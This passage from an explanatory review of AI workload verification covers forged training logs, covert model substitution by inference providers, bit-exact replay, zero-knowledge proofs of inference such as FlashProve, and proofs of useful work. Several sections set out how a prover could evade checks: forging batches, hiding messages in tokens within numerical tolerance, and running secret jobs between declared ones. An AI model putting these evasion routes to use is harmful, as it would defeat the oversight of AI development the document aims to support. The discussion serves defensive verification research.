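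Several papers had presented forging as a threat without measuring hardware noise. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured it on four small networks, the largest with 5.7 million parameters, by recomputing each logged step ten times. With 32-bit numbers, honest repeats on the same hardware differed by about one millionth at most, and forging a whole batch left an error at least 10,000 times larger than the noise. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training large models, the noise was greater, and the forging error was about 100 times larger than the noise.

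Replacing a single example in a batch is harder to detect, because the other examples dominate the average gradient. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, the error was sometimes no larger than the noise. But the error varied widely during training, and a prover who wants to erase an example from the log has to replace it in every epoch.

These results assume that the verifier sets δ accurately. Suliman and colleagues found errors of around 10⁻⁸ when they retrained one small network on the same type of GPU, and around 10⁻⁷ when they switched between an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100. With deterministic settings, the error was zero on the same type of GPU but rose to 10⁻⁶ between the two types. A verifier that calibrated δ only on its own GPUs could therefore reject an honest log from a different type of GPU. This should be manageable in a monitored data centre, because inspectors who have counted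 the chips know which type to calibrate on.

### Logs of billion-parameter runs

In September 2026, two groups published logging systems for models with more than a billion parameters. One removed the tolerance, and the other fingerprinted the weights at every step with little overhead.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens so that any step can be reproduced bit for bit on other hardware. Their software fixes the order of every sum and keeps the data in the same order however many GPUs take part. They recorded a hash for each of the 80,957 steps and released a checkpoint every 100 steps. An auditor can check a step on a single machine by computing the shares of all 48 GPUs one after another and comparing the result with the published run. Because the auditor can demand an exact match, a forger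 cannot pass off a forged batch's error as numerical noise. Suliman and colleagues cite a proof that existing forging methods cannot reach zero error.

Repeating the whole run on one machine is impractical, so Donaghy and colleagues want to split the steps among many independent auditors. How many steps the auditors need to check depends on what they are looking for. If a tenth of the steps were false, 60 random checks would have a 99.8% chance of finding at least one. If undeclared data had entered only ten steps, even 1,000 checks would have about a 12% chance of finding any of them.

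The drawback is that training took about five times as long as with ordinary PyTorch code on the same 48 GPUs, using 5% of their peak capacity instead of 27%. A developer of a leading model would probably not accept this slowdown unless forced to. The experiments measured speed and model quality but did not include attempts to cheat.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that runs much closer to normal speed. It is mainly meant to let researchers certify published results. Before and after each update, a program on the trainer's machine fingerprints the weights by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed set of vectors and hashing the much smaller result. The program also hashes the data and the optimiser's internal state, and links each record to the previous one. The fingerprint at the end of one step must match the fingerprint at the start of the next, so the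 trainer can't swap in other weights between steps.

The program then uses a hash of the record to decide whether to replay the step. By then the trainer has committed to the outcome. On average, the program replays 1% of steps. The replay runs immediately on the same machine, so the trainer doesn't need to store a checkpoint for it, and there are no differences between GPU types to account for. Each false step has a 1% chance of being replayed, so the chance that at least one of 300 false steps is replayed is 95%.

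Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest model, logging increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Zero-knowledge proofs of training are still too slow for models of this size. Their system detected added, removed and substituted data with near certainty at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. In the same comparison, Choi and colleagues' memory test did not reliably detect added data.

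The weak point for an international agreement is the checking program, which runs on the trainer's own machine. The fast version relies on scrambled code that Liu and Sharma assume the trainer cannot alter, copy or imitate. That assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, but it is much harder to rely on when the trainer is a government that owns the machines and can have a team of engineers study the code for months. A verifier could instead replay the steps on its own hardware, but it would need stored checkpoints and either a tolerance for numerical differences or the slow arithmetic of OPEN-1B.

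### Other runs on the same chips

Even an exact replay cannot reveal an undeclared job. If the 48 GPUs that trained OPEN-1B had alternated between that run and a secret one, the declared run would have taken longer, but every hash would have been the same.

To judge whether a run took too long, a verifier would have to know how fast it could have been, which is the same difficulty as in compute accounting. Donaghy and colleagues report that hashing took about 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step, and they expect to eliminate nearly all of this by moving the hashing onto the GPUs. A prover who had secretly done this already could produce an identical log in about four fifths of the declared time and use the rest for hidden work.

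*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists proof of learning and the verification of compute workloads as separate problems. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol cannot reveal a model its developer has not disclosed. They compare the protocol to the inspections of nuclear launchers under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, and contrast it with the IAEA's monitoring of uranium enrichment, which is meant to catch a new weapon while a state is still making the material for it.

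## Re-running inference to catch swapped models and extra work

A customer who pays for answers from a large AI model faces a smaller version of the verifier's problem. The provider can save money by answering with a smaller model, or with a quantised copy of the right one, which stores each weight in fewer bits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution. The swap is hard to prove because the customer sees only the text, not the weights or the machines.

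Some auditing methods work under these conditions using only the model's answers. A verifier of an AI agreement can also ask for the weights and rerun the declared model.

### Tests that use only the answers

A language model usually picks each token at random, using probabilities it has calculated, so two identical copies can answer the same question differently. An auditor therefore has to compare many answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a two-sample test, which checks whether two collections could have come from the same source. The auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how much the two sets of answers differ. To find out whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor can pool the answers, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often the groups differ at least as much as the original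 sets did. The paper also provides a million completions from five models, including quantised and watermarked versions, for testing other methods.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test to three shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models. It covered eight model configurations and four benchmarks, with a 5% significance level. At one service, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 failed the test on competition mathematics and advanced science questions. Results from a separate fingerprinting method were broadly consistent with these findings.

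A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. It means only that the test detected no difference in the sampled answers, and the researchers warn against treating it as proof of faithful serving. Failures also need careful interpretation, because an auditor who runs 32 tests at the 5% level on honest services should expect one or two failures.

Providers can also swap the model for only some requests, which is much harder to detect from the answers. Suppose the declared model answers "yes" to some question 60% of the time and a cheaper model does so 40% of the time. If the provider always uses the cheaper model, about 47 answers give the auditor an 80% chance of noticing, at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the provider uses it for one request in ten, the share of "yes" answers only falls from 60% to 58%, and the auditor needs about 4,700 answers. The number needed grows roughly as 1/f², where f is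 the share of requests the provider swaps. A test that uses many prompts and whole answers needs fewer, but the number still rises steeply as the share gets smaller.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses this mixed routing. Its benchmark has 16 models from 10 families, including several Claude, DeepSeek and GPT models, so it covers swaps within a family as well as between families. The auditor builds a reference fingerprint for each model and uses these to reject false claims, identify the model that answered, and estimate what share of requests went to a substitute.

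### Re-running the declared model

A verifier that has the declared model's weights can check each answer separately, by feeding the logged prompt and answer into the model and testing whether it would have produced that answer. If one answer in ten came from a cheaper model and replay always detects the swap, replaying 16 answers gives an 80% chance of catching it. The example above needed 4,700 answers for the same chance.

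Replay can also be much faster than the original work. The provider had to generate the answer one token at a time, but the verifier already has every token and can process them together, as in prefill. TOPLOC uses this idea. The provider commits to a compact encoding of some of the model's intermediate values, and the verifier recomputes and compares them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose developers used TOPLOC to check inference on computers they did not control. It reports that a verifier can audit the commitments up to 100 times as fast as the provider generates the answers. The verifier can save more work by checking only random batches. Providers receive rewards for valid batches and penalties for invalid ones, and since they don't know which batches the verifier will check, they have a reason to do all of them honestly.

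In *DiFR* (2025), the verifier decides whether the provider followed the specification, with any differences due to harmless numerical noise, or departed from it, for example by using other weights, lower precision or different sampling settings. The specification includes the seed of the random number generator that picks the tokens, so the verifier can work out which token the model should have picked, rather than only whether a token was plausible. The verifier then scores how far the answer differs from its own calculation, and accepts or rejects the answer by comparing the score with a threshold. Setting the threshold requires knowing how large the harmless noise can be.

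### Why honest results differ

The noise comes from rounding, which can make the total depend on the order in which numbers are added. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits, and near 100 million the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. But in 10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1), the sum in brackets should be −99,999,999, which rounds to −10⁸, so the total is 0.

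A language model adds up thousands of products to get each entry of a matrix multiplication. A GPU splits these sums into pieces, computes the pieces in parallel and combines them. The split depends on the chip, the software version and the shape of the matrices, which depends on the number of requests in the batch. The circuits also differ between chips. One four-term sum comes out as 0 on an NVIDIA L40S and as 0.002, the right answer, on an A100.

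The errors are usually tiny. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports measurements on software that turns text into lists of numbers for search. With the PyTorch library on a GPU, changing the batch size changed any number by at most about 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻⁴ in 16-bit arithmetic. Repeating a run with the same batch size gave identical results.

When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. The verifier therefore feeds in the logged tokens instead of generating a new answer and comparing the two texts.

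### What a tolerance lets through

The obvious solution is to accept results that are close enough. *Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks* (2025) argues for this because neural networks are robust to small rounding differences and users rarely notice them. It proposes counting an output as correct if it falls within a tolerance set for the particular model and operation. That is reasonable for a customer, who cares about the answer, but a verifier looking for freed capacity also has to know which other computations could produce outputs within the tolerance.

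In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) measured this by replaying inference on a different GPU generation than the original run used. The table compares the effect of undeclared changes with the noise from switching GPUs. A ratio near 1 means the change can't be distinguished from that noise.

| Undeclared change | Ratio in prefill | Ratio in decode |
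|---|---|---|
| Different 4-bit format for the weights | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Different implementation of attention, a core operation of the model | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Different batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Switching one optimised kernel on or off | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Splitting each layer over a different number of GPUs | 0.90 | not measured |

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU. A verifier that allows for a different type of GPU would catch the change in number format but miss the last three changes, all of which can affect how fast a job runs. For example, an undeclared kernel that ran a chatbot 1.2 times as fast would cut the chatbot's share of the cluster from 60% to 50% and free 10% of the cluster for hidden work.

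The substitutions that save the most compute are easier to detect. Cankaya found that numerical precision and quantisation format had the largest effect on the results, followed by the attention method, the type of GPU, and then everything else. A prover that secretly halves the precision would therefore have trouble staying within a sensible tolerance. Substitutions that save less are harder to detect, and so are messages that a prover hides in its answers by choosing among tokens that are all within the tolerance.

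### Replaying an answer bit for bit

Cankaya's main result is that verifiers usually don't need a tolerance. The experiments used two popular inference engines, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, in their standard form and without the settings that make results repeatable but slow inference down. They covered models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, at precisions from 16 bits down to 4 and with prompts typically 10,000 tokens long. Under the same conditions, repeated runs nearly always matched bit for bit.

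Cankaya ran one model ten times on each of seven NVIDIA products. Every product reproduced its own results exactly, and the individual card made no difference. Two versions of the H100 and the newer H200 also matched one another, but the A100, A40 and L40S each gave different results from these three. Switching between two older versions of NVIDIA's CUDA software, 11.8 and 12.1, changed the model's internal values by 1–5%, but moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100.

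So most of what looks like randomness comes from conditions that the verifier doesn't know. For an exact replay, the prover has to record five things:

1. the type of GPU;
2. the exact weights, in the number format used;
3. how it divided the model among GPUs, for prefill and decode separately;
4. the software versions and any custom kernels;
5. the batch size at each forward pass, meaning each run through the model.

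The first four rarely change during a deployment. The batch size changes constantly as requests come and go, but recording it takes only one whole number per pass. If the engine handles prefill and decode in the same pass, the prover must also record each request's phase and length.

Some software does behave randomly. In certain kernels, parallel threads add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and that order varies with the state of the chip's memory and its clock speed. One such kernel caused repeated runs of Qwen 3 8B to give different results, and the differences disappeared when Cankaya used another kernel for the same weights. Repeated runs of Kimi-K2-Thinking also differed, because of how the software unpacked the model's 4-bit weights. An agreement could ban such kernels, which have become rare in inference.

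The verifier doesn't need the same GPUs as the prover. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of the GPU. In tests on blocks of Qwen3 4B, a small model, it reproduced the feed-forward calculations of four GPU types with no errors. It also matched all 71 million values in the more complicated attention block at a length of 4,000 tokens. It sometimes fails to reproduce H100 results for inputs shorter than 250 tokens, because NVIDIA's library can then select a kernel whose workings are secret. In one test at 100 tokens, 37.9% of the values in one layer were wrong.

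The emulator also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, as most leading models do. Cankaya got identical results when rerunning several such models on real GPUs, and expects the emulator to need no new kinds of arithmetic for them. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate system that exactly reproduces an NVIDIA GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor.

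### What exact replay costs

The prover's overhead is small because it can store a hash of one late value, such as the model's internal state at the last layer and last token, instead of all the intermediate values. That late value depends on the whole calculation before it.

For the verifier, the cost depends on the sample. Running text through a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token. With 100 billion active parameters and 3,200 conversations of 6,000 tokens, the total is

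2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8×10¹⁸ operations.

As in the earlier spot-check example, that sample is large enough to find misreporting in 0.1% of records. Cankaya calculates that three current server processors could do the arithmetic in a day, but that imitating the GPU's rounding would take at least ten times as many, so the verifier would need about 30. A larger sample of 32,000 conversations, each 100,000 tokens long, would require about 275 processors without that overhead and 2,750 with it. The smaller sample is about a hundred-thousandth of the daily computation behind OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models.

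To reproduce every bit, a verifier using GPUs has to follow the order of additions in the original decode passes, so it loses some of the speed that makes approximate replay attractive. Processing a logged answer all at once changes the matrix shapes and therefore the rounding. When Cankaya replayed decode this way, even on the same type of GPU, the effect of the original batch size was no longer detectable.

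### Undeclared requests in a declared batch

Batch size affects rounding, which complicates replay but can also expose hidden work. Suppose a server declares that it processed 16 requests together when it processed 17. The extra row in the matrices may have led the software to choose a different kernel or divide the sums differently. If so, the 16 declared answers carry slightly different rounding errors, and a replay with 16 requests produces a hash that doesn't match. If the prover admits to 17, the verifier can demand the seventeenth request and replay that as well.

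A prover that added 16 undeclared requests to every declared batch of 64 would be running a fifth of its requests in secret. The signal could therefore be valuable, but it has several limits.

With long prompts, the effect of batch size on the results can disappear. In Cankaya's tests, prefill gave the same result for every batch size once sequences exceeded about 4,000 tokens. OpenRouter's average prompt is around 5,400 tokens, so much ordinary prefill could fall in this range. In decode, some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, gave identical results, but this happened less often as sequences grew longer. A 600-token answer takes about 600 passes, and later passes reuse stored values from earlier ones, so an extra request that stayed in the batch throughout would have many chances to affect the results. Cankaya did not run a cheating experiment to measure how often the verifier would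 catch such a request.

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This makes replay simpler, because the prover doesn't have to record the batch size, but it also removes the trace that an extra request would otherwise leave. One set of these kernels reduced throughput by about 20%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own. If batch-invariant kernels become standard, an agreement might have to require provers to use kernels whose results depend on batch size.

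Rounding reveals how many requests were in the batch, but usually not what they were. Cankaya never saw the text of one request affect the results of another, so a verifier who wants to know that all 17 requests were the declared ones has to check each of them. *Signed but Steerable* reports an exception, an 8-bit method whose results moved by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs, because it sets its numerical scale from the whole batch. With such a method, a hidden request would change the other results more, but the verifier would need the entire batch to replay any part of it.

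### A separate job between batches

Cankaya did not test a hidden program that takes turns with the declared one, but the explanation for the batch effect implies that it would not change the declared program's answers. The declared program waits while the hidden one runs, then resumes with the same matrix shapes and the same order of additions, so every bit of its output is the same. Kernels with unordered additions might give different results after an interruption, but their results vary between honest runs anyway, so the verifier couldn't tell that a hidden program caused the change.

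Replaying inference therefore has the same gap as replaying training. A secret job that alternated with the chatbot would slow the chatbot's responses or run when no requests were waiting, but the hashes don't record timing. Exact replay gives strong evidence of correctness, but its evidence of completeness covers only extra requests inside the batches the prover declared.

### Allowing only inference with approved models

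Because inference is so well suited to replay, some researchers want an agreement under which monitored chips could run only approved models and could not train new ones. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, uses the term "inference-only verification" for the mechanisms that would check this. They could include recomputing a sample of the work or cryptographic proofs that a model was run, along with measures to account for undeclared computation. Lui notes that AI 2040, a plan from the AI Futures Project, proposes starting with inference-only verification and moving to verified training later.

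There are strong technical reasons why inference is easier to re-run than training. An approved model's weights never change, so the verifier can identify them with one hash and replay any conversation from those weights and some 25 kilobytes of text. A training step, however, starts from weights that every earlier step has altered. To replay one step of Llama 3.1 405B, a verifier would need about 810 GB of weights, the optimiser's internal state and a batch of roughly 16 million tokens. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, because of the backward pass, so replaying the step would take around 8,000 times as much computation as replaying a 6,000-token conversation. Training software also uses unordered additions more often, and Cankaya's experiments did not cover training.

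David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, also makes a political argument for verification in *Recent work on AI workload verification*. He points out that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. With working verification tools, the data centres could turn back on, which would make a treaty less costly and, in his view, more likely.

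*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* combines replay with other barriers. One is to erase the machines' memory every few minutes, so that new checkpoints disappear before developers finish uploading them to inference servers. Another is to recompute outputs closely enough to cut the capacity of covert channels below 0.01%, which would stop developers from smuggling out text generated for reinforcement learning. The author thinks either measure would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible.

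Lui cautions against putting all or most technical and political bets on inference-only verification, but does not consider it useless or recommend a rush into training verification. Training verification would instead check that training keeps to agreed restrictions, such as a maximum number of operations. Lui describes this as arguably more demanding technically, but it would allow some training to continue.

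Much of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, including the batches that *INTELLECT-2* checked with TOPLOC. Every batch could pass the check and still be used for training, because the check showed only that the right model had produced the text, not what happened to the text afterwards. An inference-only agreement therefore needs to control where the outputs go, especially if unmonitored chips could carry out the training updates.

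An approved list of models also becomes outdated. If the parties later want a safer or more capable model, someone has to train it. Without a way to verify that training, they would have to trust the developer or keep using the old models. This hardly matters in a one-year pause, but an agreement meant to last a decade would need methods for verifying training, and those would take time to develop.

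Some of that development has begun. OPEN-1B was trained reproducibly, and Badash and colleagues can replay matrix multiplications exactly, for training as well as inference. Meanwhile, a rule that allows only inference depends on the measures in Lui's definition that account for undeclared computation, because replaying approved inference would miss the secret training run that the rule forbids.

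## Cryptographic proofs that a model was run

To replay an answer, a verifier needs the model's weights or a trusted facility that holds them. Developers guard their weights closely, and a government would be even less willing to give a rival's inspectors access to them. A cryptographic proof of inference lets the provider keep the weights and still show that the declared model gave the answer. The verifier can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

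In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that produces such proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists compliance with pacing rules among the possible uses. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions two reasons for developers themselves to want such proofs. The proofs can protect against insiders who tamper with a deployed model, and they can let auditors confirm that the model now running is the one that outsiders evaluated.

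### What a proof of inference states

A zero-knowledge proof, as *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) explains, lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For inference, the statement consists of two equations:

Com(W) = c and f(W, x) = y.

The provider first publishes a fingerprint, c, of the model's weights, W. Later, it runs the model's calculation, f, on an input x and returns an output y. The proof convinces the verifier that the provider knows some W that has the fingerprint c and for which f turns x into y. The verifier sees c, x and y, but not W.

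Checking the proof must also take much less work than running the model. A classic trick for matrix multiplication shows how. Suppose a prover claims that A times B equals C, where each matrix has 5,000 rows and columns. Recomputing AB the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications of individual numbers. The verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether A(Br) = Cr, which takes only 75 million. With arithmetic modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for p near 2³¹.

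A full proof must cover billions of steps, and ordinary spot checks would miss a single false step. Proof systems therefore encode the calculation's record with an error-correcting code, so that changing one entry changes a large share of the encoded version. If two different records always differ in at least half of their encoded entries, 60 random checks miss the difference with probability at most 2⁻⁶⁰. The prover commits to the encoded record, and a hash of that commitment selects the entries to check, so the prover can't predict the selection and the two sides don't need a live exchange. According to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, FlashProve belongs to this hash-based family, which Anthropic expects to withstand quantum computers.

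### Commitment, proof and check

The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. The provider first encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that this setup takes about 39 minutes and can then be used for roughly 16 million requests. A client downloads about 6.5 MB once.

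To prove an answer, the provider recomputes it and records every matrix multiplication, rounding step and non-linear function. The software turns this record into a proof that each operation used the committed weights and followed the rules. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and a client can check it in 17 seconds with 24 processor threads or 21 seconds with one.

Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. In each mixture-of-experts layer, it selects one of 128 specialised parts, called experts, for each token and also runs one that all tokens share, so a token uses only about 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), the fullest press account of the technical report, explains that FlashProve takes advantage of this by covering only the experts that ran in its proof. The proof also establishes that the model selected the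 right experts. It hides the selection, the weights and all intermediate values from the client, but not the model's architecture, so a developer that keeps its architecture secret would have to disclose it.

An earlier open-source system, VerInf, proved inference for the same model. It took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens, and the proof was 93.6 GB and took 17.7 hours to check. VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, and proved a somewhat different task, so only part of the improvement over it comes from better methods.

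### The model proved and the model served

FlashProve's guarantee is exact, but it applies to an integer-only version of Maverick, converted from publicly available 4-bit weights. Integer arithmetic gives the same result in any order, so the verifier needs no tolerance for rounding. The tests aimed at 128-bit security, which means forging a proof should take on the order of 2¹²⁸ operations.

Commercial services normally run models in floating-point arithmetic. A proof about the integer model doesn't show that a floating-point version would have given the same answer, because the two versions could choose different tokens when the top candidates are nearly tied. A provider could avoid this problem by serving the integer model. Otherwise an honest provider would sometimes fail to prove its own answers, and a verifier that excused such failures would again have to set a tolerance.

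Each proof in the main test showed only that the first token after the prompt was the integer model's highest-scoring choice. In a further test, the researchers checked every token of the reply and found no measurable increase in proving time. Most chatbots, however, choose randomly among likely tokens, so their providers would have to prove something different, for example that the token follows from the model's scores and a random seed fixed in advance.

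FlashProve currently handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, about a fifth of the average prompt length on OpenRouter. Attestable, which announced its own system in August 2026, gives a limit of 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Attestable's system also converts matrix multiplications to integers, and the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results.

### What proving costs

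The technical report compares FlashProve with vLLM running an 8-bit floating-point version of Maverick on eight H100s. The comparison covers only prefill.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving one request at a time | 58 seconds each |
| Proving 24 requests together | 223 seconds, or about 9 seconds each |
| GPU time for a batch of 24, relative to vLLM's prefill | 72 times |
| The same at the heaviest load tested on vLLM | 94 times |

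Press reports usually say these proofs take 70 to 95 times as much compute as running the model normally. The ratio for a complete conversation is probably lower, because normal use also includes decode, which takes more GPU time per token than prefill, while proving a whole reply took no longer than proving one token. The ratio would be about six times higher for a provider that proved requests one at a time.

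Proving everything would still be impractical for a large service. If the chatbot company's 4,000 GPUs did nothing but prefill, it would need about 288,000 more to keep up with the proofs. A verifier could instead have the company commit to all its answers and then demand proofs for a random sample. At 9 seconds each, one H100 could produce 60 proofs in under ten minutes and 3,200 in about eight hours. Sampling has the same limits as other spot checks, but the proofs would require only a modest amount of computing.

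Proofs also arrive late. FlashProve suggests sending the answer immediately and having separate hardware prove it afterwards. 孙 points out that a user may have acted on a malicious answer by then, and that nobody can take back information leaked through it. The delay matters less to a verifier who audits last month's records.

Trusting a proof requires trusting the program that checks it. FlashProve has a fast checker in C++ and a slow one in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The developers proved in Lean that the slow checker accepts only statements covered by the protocol's security theorem, and the two checkers agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match, so someone has to compare them by hand. The program that generates the proofs isn't formally verified. A bug there shouldn't lead a sound checker to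 accept a false statement, but it could leak information about the weights.

*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing its work on FlashProve as "intermediate progress". *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy the system.

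### A proposal for training

Zero-knowledge proofs of training are much further from use. VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds to prove a single step of LoRA fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion parameters. LoRA adjusts only a small add-on to a finished model, while a full training run changes every weight over many thousands of steps. Baker and colleagues estimate that proving a full run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself.

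*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to avoid most of that overhead. Before training, the developer commits to the architecture, the data and the starting weights. During training, its GPUs hash selected intermediate results at every step, and devices on the network hash the traffic between servers. An auditor then picks a step to examine. The developer reloads the stored weights, repeats the step on its own GPUs and feeds the results into a program that generates zero-knowledge proofs. The program checks that these values match the earlier hashes, then checks a random sample of the individual operations instead of repeating the whole step.

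Unlike FlashProve, the design would check the floating-point operations the GPUs actually performed and keep the architecture secret. The developer would prove that the run began from the committed materials and that the sampled steps followed the declared procedure. The developer could also prove claims about the run so far, such as that its total computation is below a legal threshold.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues aim for a single-digit percentage overhead. They estimate 2–10% for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, mostly from making the arithmetic repeatable. For a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, they put the slowdown from repeatable arithmetic at 1.6–8.2%. This is far less than OPEN-1B's fivefold slowdown, probably in part because OPEN-1B's results had to be identical on different hardware. Hashing would add 0.5–1.5% with an optimised program that doesn't exist yet. The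 version they describe adds 1.6–3.3%, which would push the upper end of the total above 11%.

These figures exclude the computation needed to generate the proofs, so they are not directly comparable with the 500,000-fold estimate. They also assume the developer doesn't split individual layers across GPUs. When layers are split this way, which is common, existing settings for repeatable results reduce the bandwidth between GPUs by 64–89% on large transfers.

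Nobody has built the complete system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say their performance targets have not yet been measured, and they list 13 open problems. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, until mid-2029. The first version would not cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, so it would leave out much of how developers train leading models today.

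### Why a proof gives only a lower bound on work

A proof of inference shows that an output matches the function the prover committed to. For compute accounting, it can show only that the prover did at least the minimum work needed to obtain that output, which may be far less than the prover declared.

Suppose a company submits proofs for 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each, or 1,024,000 tokens in all. If every request begins with the same 800 tokens of instructions, the server can process those once and reuse the results. It then has to process only 800 + 1,000 × 224 = 224,800 tokens, about 22% of the apparent total. All 1,000 proofs are still valid, because each answer follows from its input and the committed weights.

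Research in 2026 also found that a committed model can itself be computationally trivial, in which case a valid proof establishes almost no work.

The same uncertainty affects the time spent on proving. A prover could book 58 seconds of GPU time for each FlashProve proof, the time needed when requests are handled one at a time. If it proved them in batches of 24, it would need only about 9 seconds per proof, leaving 84% of the booked time free.

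Some uses need only a lower bound on the work done. 孙 describes one that Anthropic suggests, in which a provider about to release new code proves that a model spent at least a million tokens looking for vulnerabilities in it and found none. For Maverick, a million tokens take about 3.4×10¹⁶ operations, or 85 seconds on an H100 at the rate of 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second used earlier. The proofs would let someone deciding whether to install the code confirm that the search took place. But they take about two and a half hours to generate, and a verifier looking for hidden work would learn only what the GPU did during those 85 seconds.

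### What proof of useful work adds

Proof of work, the method behind Bitcoin, gives a more reliable lower bound. A computer searches for an input whose hash falls below a set threshold. Nobody knows a shortcut, so each success is evidence that the computer made, on average, a certain number of attempts. The hashes have no other value. Proof-of-useful-work schemes try to get the same evidence from calculations somebody wants anyway.

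One approach builds on matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's work. Instead of multiplying A and B directly, the chip adds noise matrices E and F, generated from a fresh random challenge, and multiplies the sums. It then recovers the answer it wants:

AB = (A + E)(B + F) − AF − E(B + F).

If the noise matrices have a simple structure, the two corrections take little computation compared with the main multiplication. The chip hashes its partial results as it multiplies, and occasionally a hash falls below the threshold, which counts as a success. The number of successes can be used to estimate how much multiplication the chip did. With 10,000 expected successes, the statistical error is about 1%.

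The noise removes many shortcuts. Multiplying by a matrix full of zeros is trivial, but adding the noise should make it take about as much work as any other multiplication of that size. Results saved from an earlier run don't help, because the challenge is new. The lower bound depends on a conjecture that the noisy multiplication can't be done much faster.

This scheme would help with the hardest entry in compute accounting. A prover that inflated its jobs with unnecessary multiplications would have to carry them out to get credit, and the chip could not use the same operations for anything else. However, training a secret model also consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so the prover could get the same credit for it. The scheme would have to be combined with a proof that the matrices belonged to a declared job.

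### Why other jobs stay invisible

A proof that a model was run can't rule out other work on the same hardware. Two companies with identical GPUs could both answer the same 1,000 requests with the same committed model and produce valid proofs. One could then leave its GPU idle for the rest of the day while the other trains an undeclared model. The verifier receives the same evidence from both, so no check of the proofs can tell them apart. Stronger cryptography doesn't help, because every statement the companies proved is true.

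孙 notes that even if a regulator demanded proofs for all the inference a company declared over some period, the company could still have trained other models at the same time. When separate hardware generates the proofs afterwards, they also don't show which GPU produced the original answers.

Proofs of training have the same limit. A developer could prove that its declared run stayed below 10²⁵ operations while a second run, with no commitments or proofs, used more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add the network devices because a developer's own hashes could describe a consistent run that never took place. The devices might also expose a second run spread over many servers, but they can't monitor traffic between GPUs inside one server.

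Compute accounting could turn a proof of useful work into a limit on hidden work. If the proof accounted for 95% of the multiplications a GPU could do in an hour, at most 5% would be left for hidden work. The verifier would also need a trustworthy clock, a count of the chips and a reliable figure for their top speed, which the proof doesn't provide. A GPU serving a chatbot would fall far short of 95% during decode. If the proved work came to 30% of capacity, up to 70% would be unaccounted for, even with a perfect proof of every answer.

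## Telemetry and test jobs on the GPU itself

A GPU that alternates between a declared chatbot and a secret training run still gives correct answers, but its memory use, clock speeds and power draw differ from those of a GPU running only the chatbot. A verifier can look for these differences in the chip's own telemetry, or run a test job on the chip and check whether hidden work interferes with it.

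### Classifying jobs from management readings

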